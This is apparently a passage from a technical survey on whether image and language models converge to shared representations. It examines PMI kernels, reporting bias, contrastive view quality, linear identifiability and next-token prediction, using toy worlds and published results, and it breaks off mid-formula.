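In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) study training on images and captions together. They distinguish meaningful variables that a caption omits or gets wrong from private ones such as camera noise or writing style. For example, a caption for a large black cat might omit its size and call it red, which leaves only its shape intact. They prove that the best image and text representations then depend only on the meaningful variables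 that the captions neither omit nor distort.

So a jointly trained image encoder can match the text encoder by discarding the cat's size and color, which the photograph shows. Training an image encoder separately does not reward discarding them. The proof covers a simplified objective that rewards similar vectors for matching pairs and spread-out vectors overall. Cai and colleagues note that its optimum may differ from that of the usual contrastive loss.

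Joint methods don't have to discard private information. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) reports a synthetic experiment in which feature extractors trained to translate between paired representations recovered the shared factors without erasing the private ones.

For language models, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that text fully reveals the concepts behind it. They note that different combinations of concepts can produce the same words, and that a speaker's intent may never appear in the text at all. Under several conditions, a context x then has a representation of approximately

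f(x) ≈ A [log P(c | x)] + b

where the bracket lists the log probability of every combination of concepts c given the context, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The relation is exact if the context and the next word together determine the concepts, and the approximation holds when they nearly do.

The averaging formula has a similar form, since an observation affects its PMI values only through the probabilities P(z | x). With incomplete observations, an ideal learner seems to represent a range of possible events instead of a single one. But the result of Liu and colleagues doesn't determine the kernel, because A can stretch some directions more than others and can differ between models. The result also provides little information about text that leaves the concepts very uncertain.

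Weakening the assumption is useful because methods used in practice often don't enforce it. *Beyond ICA* (2026) discusses methods for recovering hidden sources from nonlinear mixtures. The theorems behind these methods often require different sources to give different data, but the paper reports that mainstream training procedures almost never enforce this, even when their theorems depend on it.

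## Whether different modalities share one co-occurrence law

Two modalities can identify every event perfectly and still lead to different kernels, because a kernel also depends on which observations the learner pairs. Huh and colleagues write the co-occurrence probability and the PMI kernel "in a modality-agnostic way", as if all modalities shared them. But a bijection between events and observations only renames the events, so it doesn't make two modalities' co-occurrence laws equal. Huh and colleagues note in a footnote that the events could be laid out in space instead of time. Pairing nearby places would generally give a different law from pairing nearby moments.

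Suppose pictures of the four toy events follow law A and words follow law B, under which opposite events occur together most often. Each picture and each word identifies exactly one event.

| PMI of event 1 with | Pictures (law A) | Words (law B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Itself | 0.652 | 0.113 |
| A neighbor (event 2 or 4) | −0.223 | −0.446 |
| The opposite event (event 3) | −0.734 | 0.470 |

The picture learner puts neighbors closest together. Inner products can't match law B exactly, and the best single-encoder kernel for the words gives opposite events the same vector. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) between the two learners is only 0.18. CKA was much higher, at 0.82 and 0.71, for the languages that used one word for two events, even though those languages lost information and the words here do not.

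### What counts as a positive pair

Learners in common use have very different rules for pairing:

| Learner | Positive pair |
| --- | --- |
| The idealized learner of Huh and colleagues | Two moments within a time window |
| SimCLR | Two altered crops of one photograph |
| CLIP | A photograph and its caption |
| word2vec | Two words a few places apart in a text |
| SimCSE | One sentence, passed twice through a network that randomly switches off some of its units (dropout) |
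| SupCon | Two images with the same class label |

*I-Con* (Alshammari, Hershey et al., 2025) arranges 23 learning methods in a table by how each one chooses an item's neighbors and how it models similarity. InfoNCE, CLIP and SupCon model similarity in the same way and differ only in how they choose neighbors.

Huh and colleagues give SimCLR and SimCSE as practical examples, but the pairs these models train on contain very little information about which inputs are alike. SimCSE's dropout pairs always contain the same sentence twice, and SimCLR's crops almost never connect two different photographs. If the two models agree about which scenes are similar, the reason is probably their architectures or earlier training.

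Different pairing rules can also produce different similarities within one modality. Isola and colleagues trained two of their classifiers with the same architecture and image size, one on movie frames paired by time and the other on photographs paired by location. Removing the color from one member of each pair cut the frame classifier's average output from 0.817 to 0.264 but barely affected the photograph classifier, which responded more to a 90-degree rotation. A movie scene tends to keep its colors, while tourists photograph the same place in different seasons and light. The pictures also differed, so the pairing rule may not fully explain the difference. The difference doesn't depend on the trained networks, because comparing color histograms alone identified pairs with an average precision of 0.90 for frames and 0.63 for photographs.

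### Words that contrast

Text resembles law B to the extent that writers mention opposites together. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, measured this in 17.7 million sentences of American English. Their score, G², compares how many sentences contain both words, one word or neither with the numbers expected by chance. Pairs of opposite adjectives averaged 2,309, synonymous adjectives 120 and unrelated adjectives 9. Opposite nouns averaged 11,144, although two pairs, "man"–"woman" and "child"–"parent", inflated that average with scores above 100,000. Opposites also appeared closer together within sentences than synonyms did.

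G² grows with the amount of evidence, so a high score doesn't imply a high PMI. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (2013) reports PMI directly, using a window of five words in the British National Corpus. The average was 1.471 for 1,358 strongly contrasting pairs, 0.412 for synonyms and 0.032 for random pairs of similar frequency. On average, though, 3,559 other words had a higher PMI with a given word than its opposite did. Text therefore only partly resembles law B, because opposites are more strongly associated than synonyms but are far from the most strongly associated pairs.

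Comparing words by their contexts, as word vectors do, doesn't remove the problem, because contrasting words in the same study also had more similar contexts than synonyms did.

Whether this causes a mismatch with images depends on the pair. Men and women often appear in the same photograph, so text and images could match for that pair. A mismatch is more likely for states that exclude each other, such as summer and winter. A writer can mention both in one sentence, but a camera won't record both within a few seconds. Neither study counted the same pairs in images, so the size of the mismatch is unknown.

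*Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (2019) gives a more optimistic view of agreement. It argues that each concept's distinctive pattern of relations in one system, such as images, recurs in text and audio, so the systems can be matched without labels. This could be true even if many opposites behave differently in text, because each concept is related to thousands of others. But the PMI claim requires the same values in every modality, not just the similar patterns that matching needs.

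### What writers leave out

Writers tend to leave out what readers can assume and to dwell on the unusual, which is called reporting bias. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) gives two examples from earlier work by Gordon and Van Durme. Web text may seldom mention that grass is green, and news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, although motorcycle crashes may be more common.

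These examples have different effects on PMI. Extra coverage of plane crashes changes how often text mentions one event. Suppose text mentions event a at a relative rate r(a), independently for the two members of a pair. Then

P_text(a, b) ∝ r(a) r(b) P(a, b)

The squared distance between the vectors of an exact PMI learner is log[P(a, a) P(b, b) / P(a, b)²]. Replacing P with P_text multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by r(a)² r(b)², so the distance stays the same. PMI learners are therefore fairly robust to this kind of bias. (The cancellation isn't exact if a time window pairs each moment with itself, because text mentions or omits that moment only once.)

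When writers don't mention that grass is green, they leave out a combination, and the effect doesn't cancel out of the PMI. If, under law A, writers skipped more than 40% of the neighboring pairs because they were too obvious but reported every opposite pair, opposites would have a higher PMI than neighbors. Reporting bias could therefore make text about a world that follows law A look more like law B.

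There is some evidence for this second kind of bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) compared the colors that text associates with objects with the colors that people consider typical. On all but one measure, the match was worse for objects with a single typical color, whose color writers have the least reason to mention. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) argues that the bias makes likely and unlikely events harder to tell apart, while impossible events are still easy to recognize because text hardly ever describes them.

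*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested language models on the typical colors of objects. Earlier studies had found that smaller models amplify reporting bias, but the results suggested that very large models such as PaLM and GPT-3 overcome some of it. This favors the broad convergence hypothesis but fits less well with the PMI account of text, because a model that corrects for what writers leave out isn't simply reproducing the co-occurrence statistics of nearby words.

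### A bound on the misalignment

The uniqueness theorem of Balestriero and LeCun assumes that the modalities share one law, but their Theorem 2 covers whitened learners whose laws differ. Let M_1 and M_2 be the normalized co-occurrence matrices of two modalities in which each event has the same overall probability. After the best rotation, the root-mean-square distance between the two k-dimensional embeddings is at most

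(2√2 / δ) × min( √k ‖M_1 − M_2‖₂ , ‖M_1 − M_2‖_F )

Here δ is the gap between the eigenvalue of the last pattern that M_2's learner keeps and that of the first pattern it drops. The norm ‖·‖₂ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The proof uses the Davis–Kahan theorem. Under this theorem, a small change to a symmetric matrix only slightly rotates the subspace spanned by a group of eigenvectors if their eigenvalues are well separated from the rest.

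In a toy example, one two-dimensional learner draws all its pairs from law A, which has a gap of 0.16, while another draws a fraction t from law B and the rest from law A. The bound on the distance between their embeddings is then 12t. At t = 0.05 the bound is 0.6, but the actual distance is zero. The mixture lowers the eigenvalue of the patterns that form the square from 0.36 to 0.336 and raises that of the odd–even pattern from 0.20 to 0.208, so both learners still find the same square. The distance stays at zero until t reaches 1/4, then jumps to 1.41 as the odd–even pattern's eigenvalue becomes the larger one. Two whitened embeddings in two dimensions can be at most 2 apart, so the bound is useless once t exceeds 1/6. It was also loose in the 300 random worlds that Balestriero and LeCun tested, where the actual distance never exceeded 18% of the bound.

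Any difference in the relative rates of pairs changes the PMI kernel, but it affects a whitened learner only if it changes which patterns are strongest. With t = 0.2, the distances in the second learner's PMI kernel are 1.29 between neighbors and 1.35 between opposites, compared with 1.32 and 1.67 under law A.

Text mentions events at different rates than a camera would record them. The theorem requires these rates to be equal, so this reporting bias makes the bound less relevant to text.

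### Good views and bad views

Co-occurrence laws can also differ in whether the two items in a pair share private details, such as a caption's wording or a photograph's viewpoint. Balestriero and LeCun call a positive pair a *good view* if it contains two observations of related states of the world, such as two descriptions of one scene, and their private details are independent. A *bad view* contains two corruptions of one observation, such as two crops of a photograph or two masked copies of a sentence, so both keep the original's viewpoint or wording.

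Their Theorem 3 gives the cost of representing such detail. For two whitened encoders with k dimensions, the average squared distance after the best rotation is at least

2k (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the smaller of the encoders' *scene-explained fractions*. An encoder's fraction is 1 if its vectors depend only on the state of the world, and 0 if the state explains none of their variation. The private details of the two modalities are independent once the state is fixed, so a direction that records a caption's wording can't correlate with anything in the picture's vector.

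Proposition 3 predicts when an encoder will use directions for private detail. A whitened learner keeps the k patterns most strongly correlated across its positive pairs. With bad views, if some private pattern has a higher correlation than the world's k-th pattern, at least one direction goes to private detail. If r directions do, the squared distance is at least 2r. With good views, private details have zero correlation, so the learner uses no directions for them if the world's k-th pattern has a positive correlation that is strictly higher than the next pattern's.

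The red and blue toy pictures show the effect. If the ink color matches in 80% of pairs, its correlation is 0.6, higher than that of any pattern of events under law A. A picture learner with three dimensions then represents ink color instead of the odd–even pattern. Its squared distance from a word learner is 2, out of a maximum of 6. If the ink colors in each pair are independent, the distance is zero.

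The states that a bad view connects depend on the data as well as the pairing rule. Masking can leave two captions of different scenes with the same words, and web texts that share a brand name can link unrelated scenes. Two modalities that both use corruptions can have different co-occurrence laws because their data overlap in different ways.

### Separately trained image and text models

Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders on the captions of 29,000 Flickr photographs, with five captions for each. The good-view encoder took its positive pairs from different captions of one photograph, and the bad-view encoder from masked pieces of a single caption. A third encoder learned to predict the next token, which they regard as another kind of bad view. None of the encoders saw an image. The table shows how much of each encoder's 32 leading directions the scene explained, how many of an item's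 ten nearest neighbors it shared with a separately trained image JEPA, and how often it ranked the right caption first among 1,000, using one rotation to match its vectors with those of DINOv2, an image model from Meta:

| Text encoder | Scene-explained fraction | Shared neighbors | Right caption first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good views | 0.804 | 6.2% | 24.6% |
| Bad views | 0.655 | 4.7% | 13.3% |
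| Next-token prediction | 0.608 | 4.2% | 11.8% |

Chance is 1% for shared neighbors and 0.1% for captions. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph at once raised its shared neighbors only to 4.3%, so the information in the extra captions doesn't explain the gain. The order of the scene-explained fractions fits Theorem 3. For good views, the theorem requires a squared distance from DINOv2 of at least 12.6, but the measured distance was 33.5 out of a possible 64, so something other than private detail must account for much of the rest.

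A video experiment varied the quality of views in both images and text, using about 7,000 clips with 20 captions each. Good image views were different frames of a clip, and bad ones were crops of a single frame. The image and text models shared 6.7% of neighbors when both had good views, 5.9% when only text did, 4.3% when only images did, and 3.9% when neither did. DINOv2, which learns from crops, agreed more with the image model trained on crops (14.4%) than with the one trained on frames (13.2%). This result is the paper's most direct evidence that similar pairing rules produce similar representations, although two crop-trained image models can also agree about image-specific details such as viewpoint.

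The largest experiment used texts from 940 million web images and scored the models on the 1,024 Wikipedia image–text pairs from the 2024 paper. The numbers are the average overlap between the ten nearest neighbors in the text model and in DINOv2, so 1 would be perfect agreement:

| Text model | Overlap with DINOv2 |
| --- | --- |
| Good views, 109 million parameters | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters | 0.154 |
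| CLIP's text encoder | 0.124 |
| Next-token prediction, same encoder and texts as the good-view model | 0.111 |
| Bad views, same encoder and texts | 0.088 |

The good-view model also scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B on CKA (0.507 against 0.418). This is striking for such a small model, but an overlap of 0.184 means the two models share fewer than two of every ten neighbors.

Good-view models also seemed to need much less training. One reached 0.109 with 21.6 million samples, about what next-token prediction reached with 900 million. That is 42 times fewer samples, but the figure probably overstates the advantage. Each good-view sample contains three texts, so the ratio is only 14 in text tokens, and Balestriero and LeCun didn't score the next-token model earlier in training. Li adds that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the views from that of repeated data.

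The 0.184 is an average over three training runs. A fourth run, with a stronger penalty against collapse, scored 0.121. Balestriero and LeCun chose the weaker penalty for later runs after seeing that score. The average of all four runs is 0.168, which is still higher than the score of any language model they tested.

The texts themselves are a bigger concern. Each image came with one text from the web and two descriptions by an image captioner, which sees the image through CLIP's vision encoder. The good-view model therefore learned from text that already contained visual information. Smaller models trained on the texts of 50 million images show how much the choice of text matters:

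| Texts for each image | Good views | Bad views |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web text and two captioner descriptions | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Two captioner descriptions | 0.096 | 0.092 |

Good views doubled the score when the texts came from different sources, but made almost no difference when both came from the captioner. Two descriptions by one captioner may use similar wording, in which case their private details aren't independent. Such pairs still helped on Flickr, where the right caption came first for 38.6% of photographs instead of 32.5%. In a test without a captioner, on about 2 million images, pairing each web text with a paraphrase by a text-only language model scored 0.060, compared with 0.055 for bad views of the web text alone. Good views seem to improve alignment, but the lead over large language models depends on the captioner's descriptions.

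### Whether the experiments support the theorem

Li argues that these results rank kinds of positive pairs by quality but do not confirm the uniqueness theorem. Captions violate the theorem's condition that every observation determines its state, and Xu found counterexamples for penalties of the same kind as the Gaussian penalty in these experiments.

A high scene-explained fraction doesn't guarantee agreement, even with the supporting theorems. In the same-state case, δ is zero and Theorem 2 gives no bound unless the learner keeps every dimension. Theorem 3 still holds, but it gives only a lower bound on the distance. Li's two uncorrelated encoders depend entirely on the state and are as far apart as possible, yet this bound is zero for them.

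The video result also depends on what counts as a state. If a whole clip is one state, a pair of its frames and a pair of its captions both link that state to itself, so the two laws are identical. If each frame is its own state, the laws may differ. Li says the same-state objection would no longer apply if measurements showed that real positive pairs connect different states. Making those measurements in two modalities would also test the shared-law assumption directly, which an alignment score can't do.

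## Whether next-token and masked prediction lead to a PMI kernel

Most text models in studies of convergence, including LLaMA and Qwen2.5, never train on positive and negative pairs. They learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Others, such as BERT, learn to fill in hidden words. Both objectives make a model fit the PMI between contexts and tokens, but the convergence claim of Huh and colleagues is about similarities between inputs, which prediction constrains much less.

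### PMI inside a softmax

PMI compares the probability of a token y in a context c with its overall probability, so

log P(y | c) = PMI(y, c) + log P(y)

In the encyclopedia sample, "rico" makes up 0.0026% of the words, and the log of that frequency is −10.55. Its PMI with "puerto" is 10.03. The two add up to about −0.51, the log of 59.8%, which is how often "rico" accompanies "puerto".

A language model turns the context into a vector h(c) and has an output vector w_y for every token. Its last step, the softmax, turns inner products into probabilities:

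P(y | c) = exp⟨h(c), w_y⟩ / Σ_v exp⟨h(c), w_v⟩

With unlimited data and capacity, the loss is lowest when these probabilities are the true ones. Taking logs gives

⟨h(c), w_y⟩ = PMI(y, c) + log P(y) + b(c)

where b(c) is arbitrary because it cancels in the softmax. This is the InfoNCE optimum with one extra term for the token's frequency. The extra term costs only one dimension, since every context vector can have a 1 in a coordinate where the token vectors have log P(y).

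In the history behind the toy world, a model that predicts the next event learns the PMI values of the ring without self-pairs: −0.128 for the same event, 0.182 for a neighbor and −0.329 for the opposite event. A single encoder can't match these values, but the softmax can because it uses separate vectors for contexts and tokens.

### The freedom to apply a linear map

The PMI kernel would require inner products between two contexts, ⟨h(c), h(c′)⟩, which the loss does not include. If we multiply every context vector by an invertible matrix G and every token vector by the transpose of G's inverse, all the scores stay the same, but the similarities between contexts generally change.

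Three coordinates are enough for the toy predictor. In one optimal solution, the context vectors of neighbors are 1.01 apart and those of opposites are 0.63 apart. We can divide the coordinate that separates odd events from even ones by three in the context vectors, and multiply it by three in the token vectors, without changing any prediction. Neighbors are then 0.54 apart and opposites still 0.63, so each context vector now has different nearest vectors.

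Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that linear maps are the only freedom of this kind. Their theorem compares two models with the same tokens and the same number of dimensions, m, that give every token the same probability in every context. In each model, the log odds of a token y against a reference token y₀ are ⟨h(c), w_y − w_y₀⟩. Choose m tokens and put their difference vectors into the columns of a matrix, L for the first model and L′ for the second. Equal probabilities then imply

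Lᵀ h(c) = L′ᵀ h′(c)

If L is invertible, h(c) equals a fixed matrix times h′(c) for every context. The theorem also requires the context vectors to span the whole space. These conditions are easy to meet for a language model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. The networks that compute the vectors can have different architectures.

The theorem assumes identical predictions, which real models never have. In experiments with finite data, Roeder and colleagues found that representations came closer to being linearly related as model capacity and dataset size increased.

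If an invertible linear map relates two models' vectors, a linear classifier that works on one model's vectors has an exact counterpart for the other's, and a word analogy that forms a parallelogram in one also forms a parallelogram in the other. But the map can change lengths, angles and nearest neighbors, which kernels and neighbor-overlap scores measure. Whitening both sets of context vectors would reduce the unknown map to a rotation, but in the toy world it would also erase the ring, as it does for a three-dimensional JEPA.

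### Nearly identical predictions

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence while their context vectors stay fixed and far from linearly related. The usual training loss also reduces KL divergence.

Their construction is easy to reproduce with four events. Suppose each event is always followed by itself. Two models place the four context vectors at the corners of a square, in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 for the first model and 1, 3, 2, 4 for the second. The context vectors have length 1, and each token vector is ρ times its context vector. The correct token then scores ρ, the two at adjacent corners score 0, and the one opposite scores −ρ. At ρ = 10, both models give the correct token a probability above 99.99%, and the KL divergence between them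 is 0.00045 nats, which goes to zero as ρ grows. But no linear map takes the first model's vectors to the second's, because events 1 and 3 are at opposite corners in the first model and adjacent corners in the second.

The difference between the two models barely affects KL divergence because they differ only in which wrong answer is *least* likely, and both give every wrong answer almost no probability. PMI is the logarithm of a probability ratio, so the models' scores can still be far apart. With event 1 as context, they differ by 10 on two of the four tokens.

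Nielsen and colleagues found substantial dissimilarity of this kind between image classifiers that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10. In synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations, so the construction seems less of a problem for large networks.

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, identifies a measure that does guarantee similarity. Logits are the scores before the softmax, here shifted to average zero over tokens in each context. The squared logit distance, d², sums the squared differences between two models' logits over all tokens, then averages the sum over contexts. If the models agree on overall token frequencies, log P(y) cancels, so d² is the squared error between their PMI tables after subtracting each context's mean.

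They prove that

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (m μ_m)

The left side is 1 when the two sets of context vectors are linearly related. μ_m is the variance of the logits in the weakest of their m directions. For the two squares, d² is 200 and μ_m is 100, so the bound is zero. The actual value is 0.5, because one direction carries over perfectly and the other doesn't carry over at all.

KL divergence controls the logit distance only if no token is too unlikely. If both models give every token a probability of at least τ in every context, then

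d² ≤ [4 (log τ)² / τ] × KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so the factor in brackets is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.001 nats would guarantee only that d² is below about 23,000, a bound too loose to be useful in practice.

Nielsen and colleagues also tested the theory on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. One group of students was trained to minimize KL divergence, and two other groups were trained to minimize logit differences. In the bird dataset, a linear classifier can read an attribute of each image, such as crest color, from the teacher's vectors with 92% accuracy.

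| Data | Student's loss | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds (33 classes) | KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| | Absolute logit difference | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| | Squared logit difference | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | – | 0.52 |
| | Absolute logit difference | 49.2% | – | 0.77 |
| | Squared logit difference | 49.3% | – | 0.76 |

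The KL students classified birds as well as the teacher, but lost nearly all the attribute information (guessing would give 3%). This is strong evidence that good predictions don't guarantee a similar representation. It is weaker evidence about the losses, because on the bird data the logit students were also closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the KL students were. Some of the gap may therefore come from poor optimization. None of these experiments used language models, and other researchers have reported linear similarity after ordinary cross-entropy training. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that something else, such as the early dynamics of training, may produce that similarity.

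### Distances that prediction does fix

Some similarities depend only on a model's predictions, so the linear freedom can't change them. One is the overlap between two contexts' distributions over the next token. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) measured this overlap with the Fisher–Rao distance, which is a decreasing function of Σ_y √(P(y | c) P(y | c′)). He compared ten models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including transformers and recurrent networks. For each pair of models, he computed the rank correlation between their distances for the same pairs of contexts. The correlation averaged 0.88 for the output distributions, 0.62 for activations in the middle layers and 0.61 for activations in the last layer.

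The models therefore agree best on the geometry that their objective determines. They also agree moderately on activation distances, which the objective doesn't determine, so something beyond the predictions must lead the models to similar solutions.

Picozzi also trained several architectures on pairs of synthetic languages with the same token frequencies and conditional entropy. Changing the language recovered more than 99% of the intended change in output geometry, while changing the architecture had almost no effect. This supports the idea that data determine what models converge to, but the shared geometry is not PMI. In the toy history, opposite events have the lowest PMI, but as contexts they are the closest together, with neighbors more than three times as far apart. This is because opposite events usually lead to the same events. Events 1 and 3 usually lead to 2 and 4, and events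 2 and 4 usually lead to 1 and 3.

A similar result holds for tokens. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, considers the distribution of contexts in which each token appears, and measures the difference between two such distributions by the Hellinger distance H:

H² = 1 − Σ_c √(P(c | y) P(c | y′))

Let D be the squared distance between the two token vectors, ε the model's prediction error and p the frequency of the rarer token. Under some regularity conditions,

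√(1 − e^(−k₁D)) − √(ε/p) ≤ H ≤ √(1 − e^(−k₂D)) + √(ε/p)

for positive constants k₁ and k₂. If the error is small, tokens with nearby vectors must therefore occur in similar contexts, and tokens with distant vectors in different ones.

Wang ran a simulation with 16 groups of related tokens and did not give the model the group labels. The distances between groups in the model had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the differences between the groups' contexts.

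The theorem is consistent with the linear freedom. Stretching the token vectors changes D but not H, so the constants must change to compensate, and the bounds can become very loose. H is never more than 1, so the bounds are also uninformative unless ε is smaller than p, which is a strict requirement for rare tokens. For "rico", the prediction error must be below 0.000026.

Even a tight version would not produce a PMI kernel, because two tokens can be close if they share contexts, whether or not they occur together, as with "coffee" and "tea" in word2vec. In the toy history, H² is 0.021 for neighbors and 0.002 for opposites.

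### Training on a finite text

As with word2vec, no finite vectors reach the optimum if some pairs never occur, and most context–token pairs never occur in any finite text. Zhao and colleagues proved a theorem in 2024 that describes what happens to the vectors, and *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) builds on it.

The theorem assumes that each context can have whatever vector minimizes the loss, that the squared lengths of context and token vectors are penalized equally, and that there are at least as many dimensions as tokens. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the logits split into two parts. One stays finite, while the other grows without limit and eventually determines the directions of all the vectors. The growing part depends only on which tokens ever follow which contexts, so if "a cup of" precedes "coffee" 900 times and "tea" 100 times,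 "coffee" and "tea" count equally.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis describe the limit with a table that has a 1 for each context–token pair that appears in the text and a 0 for every other pair, with each context's average then subtracted. This table matches the growing part exactly in symmetric cases and approximates it well in their experiments. Its strongest patterns can be meaningful. In a small dataset about organisms, the strongest pattern separated animals from plants, and the second strongest separated mammals from other animals.

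If the toy world could never jump to the opposite event, each context would have three possible continuations and one impossible one. The table would hold 0.25 for each possible continuation and −0.75 for the impossible one, regardless of how often the world stays put. In the limit, the four contexts would be equally far from each other, and the ring would disappear.

The penalty matters for convergence because, when it is equal on context and token vectors, the best solution is unique up to a rotation. Stretching one set and shrinking the other would raise the total penalty. For the original toy history, a very small penalty selects the solution with distances of 1.01 and 0.63. This effect may be one reason real models agree more than their predictions require. However, the theorem applies to a penalty on the vectors themselves, while weight decay in a real network acts on the parameters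 that produce them.

In the extreme case, every context in a text occurs only once, with one continuation. Nearly all long contexts are like this. If all next tokens are equally frequent, contexts with the same next token should in theory collapse to one vector, and the vectors for different next tokens should all be equally far apart, so they would retain no information about similarity of meaning.

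*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tested this with 800 artificial sentences. Each had an identifying number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The correct next token named the combination, such as "red circle", so no two of the eight combinations shared a next token. After 30 passes through the data, the largest transformer gave more similar vectors to sentences that shared a color or a shape. After 10,000 passes, this structure had weakened and the vectors had moved toward equal separation. The same sequence occurred in two more complex artificial languages.

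These experiments cast doubt on the idea that more training always brings a representation closer to a table of real-world similarities. When contexts were unique, the useful similarities appeared before training reached the optimum and then faded. Language models typically see each document only a few times, so their training may end long before this happens. In that case, a theory of the optimum doesn't explain their similarities.

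### Masked words and conditional PMI

A masked language model predicts a hidden word from all the other words in the sentence. It therefore learns how much one word reveals about another when the rest of the sentence is already known. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, define this contextualized PMI as

CPMI(w_i, w_j) = log [ P(w_i | all other words) / P(w_i | all other words except w_j) ]

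The PMI of "crows" and "retreated" is the same in every sentence, but their CPMI can be high in "I see that the crows retreated" and low in "The mongoose pursued by crows retreated", where the mongoose retreated.

Conditioning can remove an association or create one. In the toy history, an event and its opposite have a PMI of 0.036 when they are two steps apart. Once the event in between is known, the first event gives no information about the third, so their conditional PMI is zero. Conditioning creates an association when coin tosses come in groups of three and the third is heads exactly when the first two differ. Any two tosses in a group have a PMI of zero, but once the second is known, the first determines the third, so their conditional PMI is log 2.

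*On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (Zhang and Hashimoto, 2021) shows that masked training gives good estimates of the conditional mutual information between two positions, which is the average of conditional PMI over the words that could fill them. The error is at most the model's average KL divergence from the true distribution. The paper also shows why conditioning is useful for grammar. Words in the same text often have a high PMI just because they share a topic. If the rest of the sentence leaves H nats of uncertainty about the topic, the topic can change the conditional mutual information by at most 2H nats.

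To test whether these quantities reflect grammar, both research groups linked the words of each sentence into the tree with the highest total association and counted how many links matched a linguist's analysis. Zhang and Hashimoto used 389 newspaper sentences of at most ten words, and Hoover and colleagues used 1,700 of any length.

| How the words are linked | Zhang and Hashimoto | Hoover and colleagues |
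| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 28.5% | 22% |
| By pairwise PMI | 33.9% | 39% |
| By conditional PMI from BERT | 52.4% | 46% |
| By conditional mutual information from BERT | 58.7% | – |
| Each word to the next | 54.1% | 49% |

Conditional PMI did much better than pairwise PMI, but in both studies it did slightly worse than linking adjacent words. Only the averaged version beat that baseline, and Zhang and Hashimoto report similar results for longer sentences. Most of BERT's advantage over pairwise PMI came from adjacent words. Hoover and colleagues found that pairwise PMI recovered 19% of the links between non-adjacent words and BERT recovered 21%. Adding a training objective based on syntax trees raised another model's score only from 44% to 45%.

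Masked models learn more than a PMI table, though what they learn is only loosely tied to grammar. Their conditional PMI estimates change with each sentence, so they can't serve as one fixed kernel over words. The estimates also come from output probabilities, not from inner products between word vectors. True conditional PMI is symmetric, but masked training doesn't force a model's estimates to be.

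### N-gram PMI inside Pythia

A next-token model has its own version of conditional PMI. The identity from the start of this section expands into one term for each earlier token:

log P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) = log P(x_t) + PMI(x_t, x_{t−1}) + PMI(x_t, x_{t−2} | x_{t−1}) + …

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, looked for these terms inside two language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They fitted a linear function, called a probe, to the models' internal vectors and tested it on word sequences that it had not seen. R² is the share of the variation that the best layer's probe explained:

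| Quantity | Pythia-410M | Pythia-1B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log probability of the token alone | 0.890 | 0.886 |
| Log probability given one previous token | 0.835 | 0.824 |
| PMI with the previous token | 0.644 | 0.625 |
| Log probability given two previous tokens | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| PMI with the token before that, given the previous one | 0.157 | 0.179 |

Token frequency is the easiest part to recover, and it accounts for much of the success in recovering conditional probabilities. PMI with the previous token is also fairly easy to recover, but the next term can barely be recovered. Noise may explain some of this drop, because the targets came from raw counts in a separate Wikipedia corpus, where many three-token sequences are rare.

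The probes also can't establish that the models have a PMI kernel. They use a linear function to read PMI from one vector, whereas a PMI kernel requires the inner product between two vectors to equal PMI.

Training doesn't seem to end at simple token statistics, either. Wang and colleagues found that the models' predictions were closest to plain token frequencies after 256 of 143,000 training steps for the smaller model and 128 for the larger. The predictions then moved away from those frequencies, though the probes could still recover them.

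### The case for treating prediction as contrast

The distinction between prediction and contrastive learning is arguably superficial. If the candidates in InfoNCE are all the tokens in the vocabulary, once each, the loss is identical to the softmax loss. In 2019, Kong and colleagues used this connection to describe BERT and similar models as InfoNCE learners. The frequency term appears only because the negatives don't follow the token frequencies. If they did, the best scores would be PMI plus an offset.

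This argument is correct about the loss, but it doesn't establish a PMI kernel. Huh and colleagues get the kernel in their derivation by passing both members of a pair through one encoder. InfoNCE with two encoders has the same linear freedom as next-token prediction, and the theorem of Roeder and colleagues covers both. Many language models use one table of vectors for input and output tokens, but the layers in between still make h(c) a different function from w_y.

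Balestriero and LeCun make a related comparison with JEPAs. Their Proposition 4 splits the next-token loss into two terms:

−⟨h(c), w_y⟩ + log Σ_v exp⟨h(c), w_v⟩

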